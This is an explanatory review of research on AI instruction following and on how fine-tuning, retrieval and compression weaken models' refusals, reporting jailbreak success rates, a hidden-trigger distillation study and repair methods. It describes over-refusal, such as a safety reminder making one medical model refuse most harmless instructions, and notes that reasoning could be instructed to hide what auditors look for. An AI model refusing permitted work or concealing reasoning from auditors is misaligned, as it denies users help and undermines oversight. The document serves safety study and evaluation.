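A programmer may tell a coding agent at the start of a project never to delete a file without a backup, and expect it to follow that rule for days. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether agents keep following such instructions, using 100 software projects. Each project has a file of standing rules and about seven rounds of requests, in which the user adds constraints and replaces earlier ones. A project contains 91 constraints on average, or 13 per round. Scripts check the simple constraints, and a second agent checks the rest by inspecting the code and the record of the work.

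GLM-5.2, the best of 11 models, still broke about 20% of the constraints. Most of the models met every constraint in fewer than 10% of rounds. That rate is low largely because there were so many constraints. A model that met each of 13 independent constraints 80% of the time would meet all of them only about 5% of the time. Few users impose 13 new rules at every step, so the share of constraints a model meets is a better guide to its performance in ordinary use than its share of perfect rounds.

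Compliance fell quickly as the coding sessions went on. ComplexIF, by contrast, found no detectable effect of conversation length between 4 and 10 turns, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. The difference may arise because the model writes only the last reply in ComplexIF, where the earlier replies are fixed text. A coding agent builds on its own earlier work, so its mistakes can accumulate and it has to read far more material.

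Over long sessions, the agents in Wen and colleagues' test followed the standing rules better than the user's later instructions. They also followed new instructions better than changed ones, a weakness that a test would miss if it only added instructions. A test that checked only the finished program would miss many broken rules, because agents met all the functional requirements much more often than they obeyed all the rules about how to do the work.

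### When the developer and the user disagree

A user may ask for something that contradicts the developer's system prompt. Suppose a bank's system prompt limits the model to discussing the bank's own accounts, and a customer asks it to ignore that rule and recommend a rival bank's account. The model should normally follow the bank's rule. If the system prompt only sets English as the default language and the customer asks for French, the model should probably switch, because a default allows the user to choose something else.

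Most of the tests above avoid such cases on purpose. Zhou and colleagues removed contradictory combinations from IFEval. In the half of ComplexIF that programs check, the simulated user never asks for a format, so that no request can clash with a constraint. This keeps the scoring fair, but a high score is therefore no evidence of how a model handles a conflict.

Xu and colleagues point to two tests that deal directly with system prompts. SysBench measures whether a model keeps following the system prompt over several turns, and IHEval, from 2025, measures whether a model follows the system prompt when a user's instruction conflicts with it.

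A test of whether a model puts system instructions ahead of conflicting user requests has to include the same system instruction with and without a conflict. Suppose a bank's model is told to discuss only the bank's own accounts. It complies in 190 of 200 ordinary conversations (95%) and in 130 of 200 where the customer asks it to break the rule (65%). The 30-point difference is the effect of the conflict. The 65% alone could also come from a model that often breaks the rule even when no customer asks it to.

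The test also needs cases in which the model should do what the user asks. Otherwise a model that ignored every user request touching on the system prompt would get full marks, as would a program that refuses everything on a test containing only requests that should be refused. There is some evidence that pressure from users matters. In the RuLES scenarios, greater capability helped models much less when a user tried to trick them into breaking a rule.

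### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users may want to control that too. They might ask for reasoning in their own language so they can follow it, or for shorter reasoning to save money. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined 300 maths, science and common-sense questions with six kinds of instruction about the reasoning: to use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use the JSON data format, write only in capitals, or avoid commas.

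Across the six open-weight models tested, an average of only 15.6% of the reasoning met its instruction, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to reasoning written out in the visible response. The best model, from the Qwen3 family, scored 25.0% in its reasoning and 78.7% in its response. Results varied widely between instructions. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model ever reasoned in capitals or in JSON.

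Telling a model that it had failed and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, though no model reached 45%. Fine-tuning also raised compliance but lowered accuracy. After a short round of training on examples of reasoning that followed instructions, GPT-OSS-20B went from 11% to 27% compliance, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Longer training raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%.

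All six models date from 2025. Newer models follow constraints on their answers much better, as rising IFBench scores show, but this is poor evidence that they also follow constraints on their reasoning better. Scores for the two kinds of constraint differed by 42 points in the models Kwon and colleagues tested. Outside researchers couldn't run this test on closed models at the time because the companies' services did not reveal the full reasoning.

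Kwon and colleagues argue that models whose reasoning follows instructions would be easier to audit. That is plausible when the instruction is to list each step and its evidence. But someone could also instruct such a model to leave out whatever an auditor looks for, so a low score is not entirely bad.

### Why perfect obedience is not the goal

A model that followed every instruction would also write a fraudulent bank message if asked. Tests such as IFEval consist of ordinary requests, so they measure instruction following only in cases where the model should comply. Their scores have to appear next to a refusal rate for harmful requests. Training can also raise the instruction-following score while lowering the refusal rate, since a reward for meeting constraints does not reward refusal.

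Unnecessary refusals can raise or lower an instruction-following score. The reply "I can't help with that." has fewer than 487 words and no commas, so a program would count it as following an instruction to stay under 487 words or to avoid commas. It would fail an instruction to write at least 400 words. Suppose one model refuses 10% of harmless prompts, fails on all of those, and follows the instructions in 90% of the rest. It scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, the same as a model that never refuses and follows the instructions in 81% of prompts. The first model needs to refuse less and the second needs to follow instructions better, so testers should count refusals separately before they check the constraints.

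A harmful request can contain instructions that the model should still follow. If the user asks for the bank message in French, the best response is a refusal in French. A tester who records only whether the model complied would count that response as a failure, and one who records only refusals would score it the same as a refusal in English. Recording both the refusal and its language would show that the model declined the fraud but followed the harmless instruction.

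## How training that raises scores can weaken refusals and obedience

Suppose a hospital wants a model that is good at medicine, so it fine-tunes an open-weight chat model on thousands of exam questions and their correct answers. For each question x with correct answer y, the training program changes the weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(token t of y | x, earlier tokens of y)

When a model is trained on exam questions, the loss falls as the model gives correct answers a higher probability. The loss doesn't include responses to harmful requests. Two versions of the model that give the same probabilities on the exam questions therefore have the same loss, even if one refuses harmful requests less often than the other, so nothing in the training preserves refusals.

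This explains why refusals can change, but not why they usually become less common. A likely reason is that every training example pairs a question with an answer, so the model trains on thousands of answers and no refusals.

The same gap exists when developers train a model to reason. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer to a maths problem is right, a solution that ignores the user's word limit gets the same reward as one that keeps to it.

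### How training can disturb refusals

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and earlier research linked refusals to a few directions in that space. When a safety-trained model processes a harmful request, its hidden state lies far along these directions, and the model usually refuses.

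Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, propose that fine-tuning weakens refusals when its updates overlap with these directions. They split the change that a training step makes to a hidden state into a part along the refusal directions and a part at right angles to them. Then

interference = length of the part along the refusal directions / length of the whole change

A change of 3 units along the refusal directions and 4 units at right angles to them has a total length of 5, so its interference is 3/5, or 0.6. A change with an interference of 0 would not affect the refusal signal.

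Asif and Amiri measured this in Llama 3.1 8B during both ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with their own method, RefusalGuard. RefusalGuard adds a penalty to the loss for any change along the refusal directions.

| | Before training | After ordinary training | After RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Strength of the refusal signal | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Shift in the refusal directions themselves | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
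| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% | 12% |

An interference of 0.46 is far more than chance would produce. Asif and Amiri used four refusal directions, and this model's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a change in a random direction would have an interference of about 0.03.

All the figures in this table come from training on harmful examples, which reward the model for complying with harmful requests. We would expect such training to change the refusal directions. The table is therefore good evidence about how deliberate tampering works, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a hospital trains a model on exam questions.

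The penalty is a better test of cause and effect than the parallel trends, because Asif and Amiri could vary it while keeping everything else the same. With no penalty, the attack success rate was 41%. A moderate penalty cut it to 12% and lowered the score on ordinary tasks from 78.1% to 77.2%. A penalty five times stronger brought the attack success rate back to 7%, but the task score fell to 74.9%.

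There is also some evidence from inside a model given harmless training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared Llama 2 7B Chat with a public version that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine. At the layer they examined, the medical version produced a refusal signal roughly a quarter weaker in response to harmful requests, and its hidden states separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly. Almost none of the weakening came from changed weights in that layer, so the earlier layers must have passed on a weaker signal. This is only one pair of models, but the result fits Asif and Amiri's account.

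However, the distance a model's hidden states move during fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model is still safe. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on the same harmless material in nine languages. In five of the six, training in English moved the hidden states furthest from the original, yet the English-trained versions often changed least in how many harmful requests they fulfilled. This is consistent with the overlap account, which concerns the direction of a change, not its size.

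### A medical example

Asif and Amiri also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with no harmful requests. For ordinary fine-tuning, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They then tested the model on three sets of harmful requests.

| | MedQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, DirectHarm4 | Attack success, JailbreakBench |
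|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.2% | 35% | 33% | 38% |
| RefusalGuard | 77.5% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 4.5% |

Asif and Amiri give a single attack success rate for the untrained model, 7%, and don't name the set of requests they used. They don't report that model's MedQA accuracy. So harmful requests probably succeeded about five times as often after training, but the paper doesn't show how much medical skill the model gained.

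Other harmless training had much the same effect. The attack success rate was 34% to 39% after training on school mathematics and 34.5% to 39.5% after training on general instructions. Training on harmful examples raised it to between 69% and 75%. Harmless data therefore increased the rate from its 7% starting point by a little less than half as much as harmful data did.

Asif and Amiri also scored how harmful each response was, and these scores cast some doubt on the low rates for RefusalGuard. After RefusalGuard training on MedQA, the model refused 96% of the AdvBench requests, yet 24% of its responses got the highest or nearly the highest harm score. At least 20% of the responses must therefore have counted as both refusals and seriously harmful. Some may have opened with a disclaimer and then given the harmful content anyway. After ordinary fine-tuning, 42% of responses got one of these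 high harm scores. If the scores are right, RefusalGuard reduced the share of seriously harmful responses from 42% to 24%, a much smaller improvement than a fall from 35% to 4%.

### Medical, legal, financial and multilingual training

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Later studies cite *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues for this finding. The paper also showed that a few harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. The studies from 2026 measure how large the effect of harmless data is, and their results differ widely.

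*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports the smallest effects. Paramkusham fine-tuned three small chat models on healthcare, legal or financial questions, repeating each run three times, then sent each model 200 direct requests from HarmBench. The table shows the share of requests the models did not refuse.

| | Before training | Healthcare | Legal | Finance |
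|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Gemma's failures rose nearly eightfold after healthcare training, but most of the other changes are small enough to be due to chance. TinyLlama refused nothing before training, so its refusals couldn't decrease. Healthcare training may have done the most damage because its examples were mainly short exam questions, which teach a model to go straight to an answer, whereas the legal examples were long contracts and court cases. Paramkusham didn't test this explanation.

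An earlier version of the paper reported that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse 70.2% of the requests after legal training. Paramkusham's program had looked for phrases such as "I can't" typed with a straight apostrophe, but the fine-tuned model often wrote a curly one, so it missed many refusals. Correcting the program lowered the figure to 10.2%. Before accepting that fine-tuning has eliminated a model's refusals, readers should check how the researchers counted them.

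Hawkins and colleagues found much larger changes. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 everyday prompts and responses in English, and checked by hand that none touched on safety. After Gemini had translated them into eight other languages, the researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each language. They then measured how often the models fulfilled 440 harmful requests from a test called SORRY-Bench. These are the rates for the smallest model in each of three families, with the harmful requests in English:

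| Language of training | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 34.5% | 83.2% |
| English | 65.5% | 38.4% | 69.8% |
| Portuguese | 72.0% | 49.5% | 72.5% |
| Hindi | 76.8% | 50.5% | 36.5% |

Hawkins and colleagues deliberately chose settings that let training change the models a lot. With gentler settings, Gemma 3 1B fulfilled 44.1% of the harmful requests after English training, 36.8% after Portuguese and 44.8% after Hindi. These are still increases, but a developer who trains cautiously should expect changes closer to these than to those in the table.

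The language of the test mattered as well. Gemma 3 4B barely changed when Hawkins and colleagues trained and tested it in English. After training in Portuguese, it fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model. A developer who tested the model only in English would have missed this increase.

This experiment also comes close to the test needed for the invented medical exam table above, which is to fine-tune many models and compare the change in knowledge with the change in refusals. Hawkins and colleagues measured knowledge with TinyMMLU, a version of MMLU with about 100 questions. In Gemma 3 1B, versions that gained knowledge also tended to fulfil more harmful requests. In Llama 3.2 1B, harmful compliance rose while knowledge fell. In three of the other models, harmful compliance mostly fell while knowledge rose or stayed level. With so few questions,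 small changes in TinyMMLU are unreliable, and this noise could hide a weak link. Even so, if the direction of the link depends on the model, the knowledge score alone can't predict whether harmful compliance rose or fell.

### Where refusals held or improved

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with the most closely related general models. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give a patient someone else's medication. A judge model decided whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

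Seven of the 14 medical models violated these principles less often than their general counterparts. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the results varied widely between developers. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters but safer at 27 billion.

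UltraMedical, Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM all come from Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, so the choice of starting model is unlikely to explain why UltraMedical did better. The difference more likely comes from the training data or the training method. Nakao and Takemoto conclude that medical training can preserve safety when developers design for it, and that it otherwise tends to teach compliance. This is plausible, but they did not vary the data or the method, so we can't tell from their results what UltraMedical's developers got right.

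The starting model may still explain some of the other improvements. A model that already fulfils nearly every harmful request can hardly get worse, so any change will probably look like progress. This applies to TinyLlama and to Qwen3 0.6B, which fulfilled 83.2% of the harmful requests before training and fewer afterwards. But Qwen3 0.6B also became less willing to carry out harmless requests, so its drop in harmful compliance may not be an improvement. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training had damaged the model.

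A fine-tuned model can also refuse harmful requests in one kind of test and comply in another. Chhabra and colleagues tested three public versions of Llama 2 7B Chat that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law and finance. Each refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but an automated jailbreak attack succeeded against the medical version 31% of the time, the financial version 62% and the legal version 66%. Chhabra and colleagues give no figures for the original chat model under the same attack, so fine-tuning may account for only part of this weakness.

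### Reasoning training and instruction following

Training models to reason at length before they answer has greatly improved their mathematics. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called MathIF to measure how this training affects obedience. The test has 420 maths problems, from primary school to competition level, each with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as to answer in Chinese or avoid commas. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3 14B, followed every instruction on 50.7% of the problems.

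Fu and colleagues trained four models themselves to test whether reasoning training caused the disobedience, which a low score alone can't show. They trained the models on about 18,000 worked solutions from a stronger model (imitation), with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, or with both. This table shows the results for the two general-purpose models. Obedience is the share of MathIF problems on which the model followed every instruction, and maths is its average accuracy on separate maths tests.

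| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B, obedience | Qwen2.5 1.5B, maths | Qwen2.5 7B, obedience | Qwen2.5 7B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 1.2% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation | 7.9% | 4.2% | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 7.9% | 12.5% | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement only | 9.5% | 14.6% | 10.5% | 28.4% |

After both kinds of training, the 7B model was more than twice as good at maths, but the number of problems on which it followed instructions fell from 67 to 32, a drop too large to put down to chance. The results for the other models are much less decisive. The 1.5B model's falls were nine problems or fewer, and those of two models that already specialised in maths were about as small. All four models followed so few instructions before training that they had little obedience to lose. The experiment shows that training on maths can improve reasoning without improving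 instruction following, and that it seriously harmed instruction following in at least one model.

Fu and colleagues helped the 7B model stay obedient by giving it an extra reward of 0.1 for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format. After reinforcement learning with this reward, its obedience was 14.5%, close to the original 16.0%, and its maths accuracy was 24.8%. This fits the explanation at the start of this section, since the reward now included at least one formatting requirement. But the extra reward made no real difference to the two maths models.

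Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning also makes models less obedient by putting distance between the instruction and the answer. Models obeyed less often when they had reasoned for longer, but that could be because hard problems need more reasoning. However, when Fu and colleagues made a small model continue reasoning each time it was about to stop, it followed fewer instructions on the same problems. They also continued reinforcement learning on this model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it followed every instruction on 19.1% of the problems and had a maths accuracy of 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8%.

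*When Thinking Fails* (2025) separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of training. Li, Yu and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them with and without a prompt to reason step by step, using the same weights both times. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models followed fewer instructions when they reasoned first. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%, and Mixtral 8x7B improved from 53.0% to 56.4%. On ComplexBench, which combines instructions that depend on one another, every model did worse when it reasoned first, often by only a few points.

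Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 test items to find out why. Reasoning helped with demands that need planning, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter six times. It hurt when it focused on the content and neglected a simple rule, or when it led the model to add a helpful extra that broke one, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. The researchers also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words as it writes the next one. After reasoning, models gave less weight to the instruction while writing their answers. This fits Fu and colleagues' idea about distance, although the measurement alone can't show that lower attention caused the mistakes.

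Researchers have found partial remedies. Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, which raised Qwen3 32B's obedience from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered the share of problems it solved from 70.0% to 63.8%. Kwon and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a model to follow instructions about its reasoning. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which requests would benefit from reasoning and turned reasoning off for the rest. This raised Llama 3 8B's IFEval score from 59.0% to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% it had scored without any reasoning. Asking a model to check and revise its own answer worked better for some larger models but lowered many models' scores on ComplexBench.

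These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer evidence suggests that reasoning need not make a model less obedient. In the ComplexIF tests of 2026, Qwen3.5 27B did much better with reasoning switched on. Developers now often reward models for following checkable instructions as well as for correct answers, which may explain the change. The older experiments show only that rewarding correct answers alone does not protect obedience. Someone who trains a small model on maths today can still make it less obedient.

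### Adding documents instead of training

Developers can also raise question-answering accuracy without changing any weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can take the answer from those documents instead of relying on what it learned in training.

Retrieval can weaken refusals even though the model stays the same. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), a Bloomberg study by An, Zhang and Dredze, compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that retrieval can make them less safe. This happened even when a model that was safe on its own was given safe documents, so filtering the documents would not be enough.

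The overlap account can't explain this, because no training takes place. A more likely explanation is that several pages of reference material followed by a question look like a reading exercise, not like the prompts on which the model learned to refuse. Nakao and Takemoto cite research on a related weakness in robots, in which models that refused reliably in conversation refused much less when they had to produce structured commands. A company that adds a search tool to its model should therefore repeat the refusal test with the tool switched on, because a result for the model alone may not apply.

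### Repairs and what they cost

The obvious repair is to add safety examples to the training. Paramkusham tried three ways of doing this, all using a public collection of conversations in which people had marked the better of two answers. None of them made the two safety-trained models refuse more harmful requests on average:

- Training the fine-tuned model to prefer the better answers changed almost nothing, because at the chosen settings the model hardly learned to tell the two apart.
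- Mixing the better answers into the domain training raised the share of requests not refused by 9.6 percentage points on average, and by 44.7 points for Gemma 2 2B in healthcare.
- Training a separate set of safety weights and adding them to the domain weights raised it by 1.3 points, and lowered Gemma's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 3.8 points.

The examples were probably at fault, because most of the preferred answers were helpful replies to ordinary questions and few were refusals. When Paramkusham trained the original Gemma on these answers alone, the share of requests it failed to refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%. Data labeled as safety data can evidently teach a model to comply, so examples of refusals might have worked better.

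Adding a reminder to the prompt takes even less work. When Nakao and Takemoto told the 17 least safe models in their study to be responsible and avoid harmful content, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made MedGemma 4B useless as a hospital assistant, raising the share of harmless instructions it refused from 7.0% to 96.3%.

RefusalGuard works during training and lowers accuracy only slightly. With harmless training data, models trained this way scored 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points lower on their new task than models with ordinary fine-tuning. But Asif and Amiri did not test for over-refusal, so the method may also make models refuse more harmless requests.

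SPECTRA, the method that Chhabra and colleagues introduced, repairs a model after someone has fine-tuned it, with no further training. It takes the refusal direction r from the original chat model, then edits the weights of one layer in the fine-tuned model so that the layer's output h becomes

h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r

Here Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active when the model reads harmful requests, and α sets the strength of the repair. The term in brackets should be large for a harmful request, so that the edit pushes the output strongly towards refusal, and close to zero for a harmless one, so that the output stays almost unchanged.

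The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair for plainly worded requests, an automated jailbreak attack, and harmful requests from the model's own field.

| Fine-tuned model | Plain requests | Automated jailbreak | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medical | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
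| Gemma 2 9B, medical | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

SPECTRA worked very well on Gemma but only moderately on the legal and financial versions of Llama. Chhabra and colleagues adjusted SPECTRA's settings for each model, so a first attempt on a new model might do worse. Without results for the original chat models, it is unclear whether SPECTRA fully restored the safety the models had lost.

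The loss in accuracy was mostly negligible. Neither medical model's score changed on either of two medical tests. The financial version of Gemma, whose safety improved the most, also lost the most accuracy. Its score fell from 91% to 86% on a test of yes-or-no reading questions and from 80.5% to 77% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Over-refusal barely changed either. The share of 1,000 harmless instructions that the models refused rose by 0.2 percentage points on average and by at most 1.3, while five earlier repair methods raised it by 7.5 to 94 points. But these were everyday instructions from a general collection, which a model has little reason to refuse. A set like XSTest, whose harmless requests sound dangerous, would be a much harder test of whether models repaired with SPECTRA can distinguish a question about killing a frozen process from one about killing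 a person.

SPECTRA's effect on obedience is less clear. Chhabra and colleagues tested whether the models still followed an earlier instruction later in a conversation. The financial version of Gemma did so 29.4% of the time before the repair and 13.0% afterwards, while the medical version improved from 10.1% to 23.5%. Two of the three Llama versions got worse and one got better. Judging from the percentages, each model was tested on only about 70 conversations, and the models did poorly even before the repair, so much of the change may be chance. A developer who checked only the repaired financial model's refusals and accuracy would miss this possible decline in Gemma's ability to remember instructions.

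## How compression can keep knowledge and lose other behaviour

Developers compress a model so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 15 GB of disk space, or 5.4 GB after a common form of compression. Unlike fine-tuning, compression is usually meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. But it alters or removes weights, so refusals and instruction following can get worse even when the knowledge score doesn't drop.

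### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization has to round most weights. Popular 4-bit methods such as AWQ and GPTQ run some sample text through the model to find where rounding does the most damage.

Pruning removes the parts of a model that seem to matter least, by setting individual weights to zero or deleting whole layers. SparseGPT, a widely used method, chooses the zeros in each layer to minimise

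‖WX − W′X‖²

where W is the layer's original weights, W′ is the pruned weights and X is the layer's input for some sample text. The method tries to preserve the layer's output only on that text. If the text contains no harmful requests, nothing in the formula directly protects the weights that refusals depend on.

The choice of sample text can strongly affect which abilities a model keeps after compression. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 76.8% to 36.9% when the sample was ordinary web text, but only to 55.0% when it was maths and science problems. A sample of harmful requests and refusals might protect refusals in the same way, but they didn't try this.

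Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", using either text the teacher generated or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Developers often combine distillation with pruning, where they remove parts of a model and then train what remains to imitate the original.

### Why developers test knowledge first

Most research on compression judges a method by how well the compressed model predicts ordinary text and scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU. Multiple-choice tests take little compute, require no judge model and make it easy to compare a new method with older ones. For example, in *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, Nema and Kadiyala (2026) tried 72 combinations of compression settings on four small models. They call 8-bit quantization "effectively lossless" because it saved 40% to 45% of memory and reduced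 accuracy by less than 0.5%. That reasonably describes the accuracy results, but a reader could easily assume it also covers refusals.

Von Rad and colleagues suspect that this habit has shaped the methods themselves. Researchers who keep the methods that do best on MMLU and similar tests will end up with methods especially good at preserving those scores.

Multiple-choice tests may even overstate how much knowledge a model keeps after compression. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that after heavy pruning, many models could no longer produce an answer that the original model had given, but could still pick it from a list.

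### A model that kept its MMLU score

Von Rad and colleagues tested seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Besides AWQ, GPTQ and SparseGPT, they tested another quantization method (SmoothQuant), another pruning method (Wanda) and two forms of distillation (Minitron and Low-Rank Clone). They report most results as retention, which for a group of N tests is

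retention = (100/N) × Σ (compressed model's score on test i / original model's score on test i)

A retention of 100 means that the compressed model scored as well as the original on average. A striking result came from Minitron-Depth, which NVIDIA made from Llama 3.1 8B by deleting half the layers and then distilling the original model into the remaining layers.

| Test | Original | Minitron-Depth | Retention |
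|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.38 | 60.87 | 99.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.80 | 29.95 | 39.0 |
| IFBench | 28.33 | 14.00 | 49.4 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 86.97 | 35.95 | 41.3 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 86.97 | 87.90 | 101.1 |
| XSTest | 57.00 | 66.50 | 116.7 |

The half-point drop on MMLU is small enough to be chance, even with 14,042 questions. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, the original model followed its instructions on 85 of 300 prompts and the smaller model on only 42, a drop far too large to be chance. A developer who looked only at MMLU would conclude that the smaller model was as good as the original.

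The compressed model refused fewer than half as many harmful requests as the original. The summary figure for safety, an average of 86.4 across the last three retentions, understates this loss because it also includes a gain on XSTest, where a higher score means less over-refusal. A model could make such a gain by refusing less of everything, without any better judgement.

These results don't show which step caused the damage. Deleting layers may have weakened refusals, or the distillation text may have contained too few instructions and refusals to restore them. Distillation can also weaken refusals without pruning. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that student models that had already learned to refuse became more useful after distillation on harmless tasks, but also more willing to fulfil harmful requests.

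How a student learns from its teacher also affects which behaviours it inherits. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers trained teachers to refuse almost every time they saw a hidden trigger. Students trained on text from these teachers picked up behaviour that helped on benchmarks but little of the triggered refusal, while those trained on the teachers' output probabilities picked up considerably more of it. Such a trigger is much narrower than ordinary safety training, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary refusals.

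Some of the safety figures from von Rad and colleagues may also contain errors. The two original models received four scores for jailbreaks and harmful requests, and three of them are exactly 86.97. Three compressed versions of Qwen all score exactly 35.00 on jailbreaks. With hundreds of prompts per test, this many exact matches are unlikely. The jailbreak scores are also doubtful because the program that labelled the responses agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 sampled cases. It agreed on all 13 for ordinary harmful requests, so the fall from 86.97 to 35.95 on those requests is more reliable.

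### A correlation close to zero

Von Rad and colleagues also checked whether compressed models that retained more performance retained more safety. Across 17 combinations of model and compression setting, they found almost no relationship (rank correlation −0.04). Their performance measure averages knowledge, reasoning, multilingual ability and instruction following, so the result isn't about knowledge alone. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated with performance, at 0.73 to 0.90.

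A correlation near zero across only 17 pairs can't prove that performance and safety are unrelated. The pairs are not independent of one another, because all of them come from two original models and several use the same method at different settings. Even if they were independent, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.45.

Combining the two models also hid a weak positive correlation between performance and safety within each one. Calculated from the same published figures, the correlation is 0.20 among the nine versions of Llama and 0.24 among the eight versions of Qwen. The combined figure is lower because Llama's versions generally lost more performance and less safety than Qwen's, but that difference between the models is little evidence of what compression does to either one. With so few versions, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. The figures support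 the conclusion that performance was a poor guide to safety in this sample, but not that the two are unrelated.

Individual cases matter more than the correlation to a developer with one compressed model. Minitron-Depth shows that a model can keep its MMLU score while losing most of its refusals, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

### Kadadekar's search for hidden failures

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for such cases in 51 versions of six models from four families. Forty use GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at anywhere from full precision down to about two bits per weight (Q2_K). The other 11 use AWQ or GPTQ at four bits.

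A version counts as a hidden failure if its quality stays within 2 percentage points of the original's, or improves, while its refusal rate on harmful requests falls by at least 10 points. The study found nine:

| Model | Format | Change in quality (BERTScore) | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
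| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

A tenth version, Mistral 7B in Q2_K, did not quite meet the rule because its quality fell by 2.12 points. A developer who checked quality first and tested safety only in versions that looked damaged would probably have approved the other nine.

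The larger falls don't seem to depend on which model labelled the answers. A second judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. None of the ten cases changed category. The smaller falls are less certain. By the first judge's labels, no version in the Q3_K_S format changed its refusal rate by more than 8.18 points, so the Llama version in that format would not reach the 10-point threshold.

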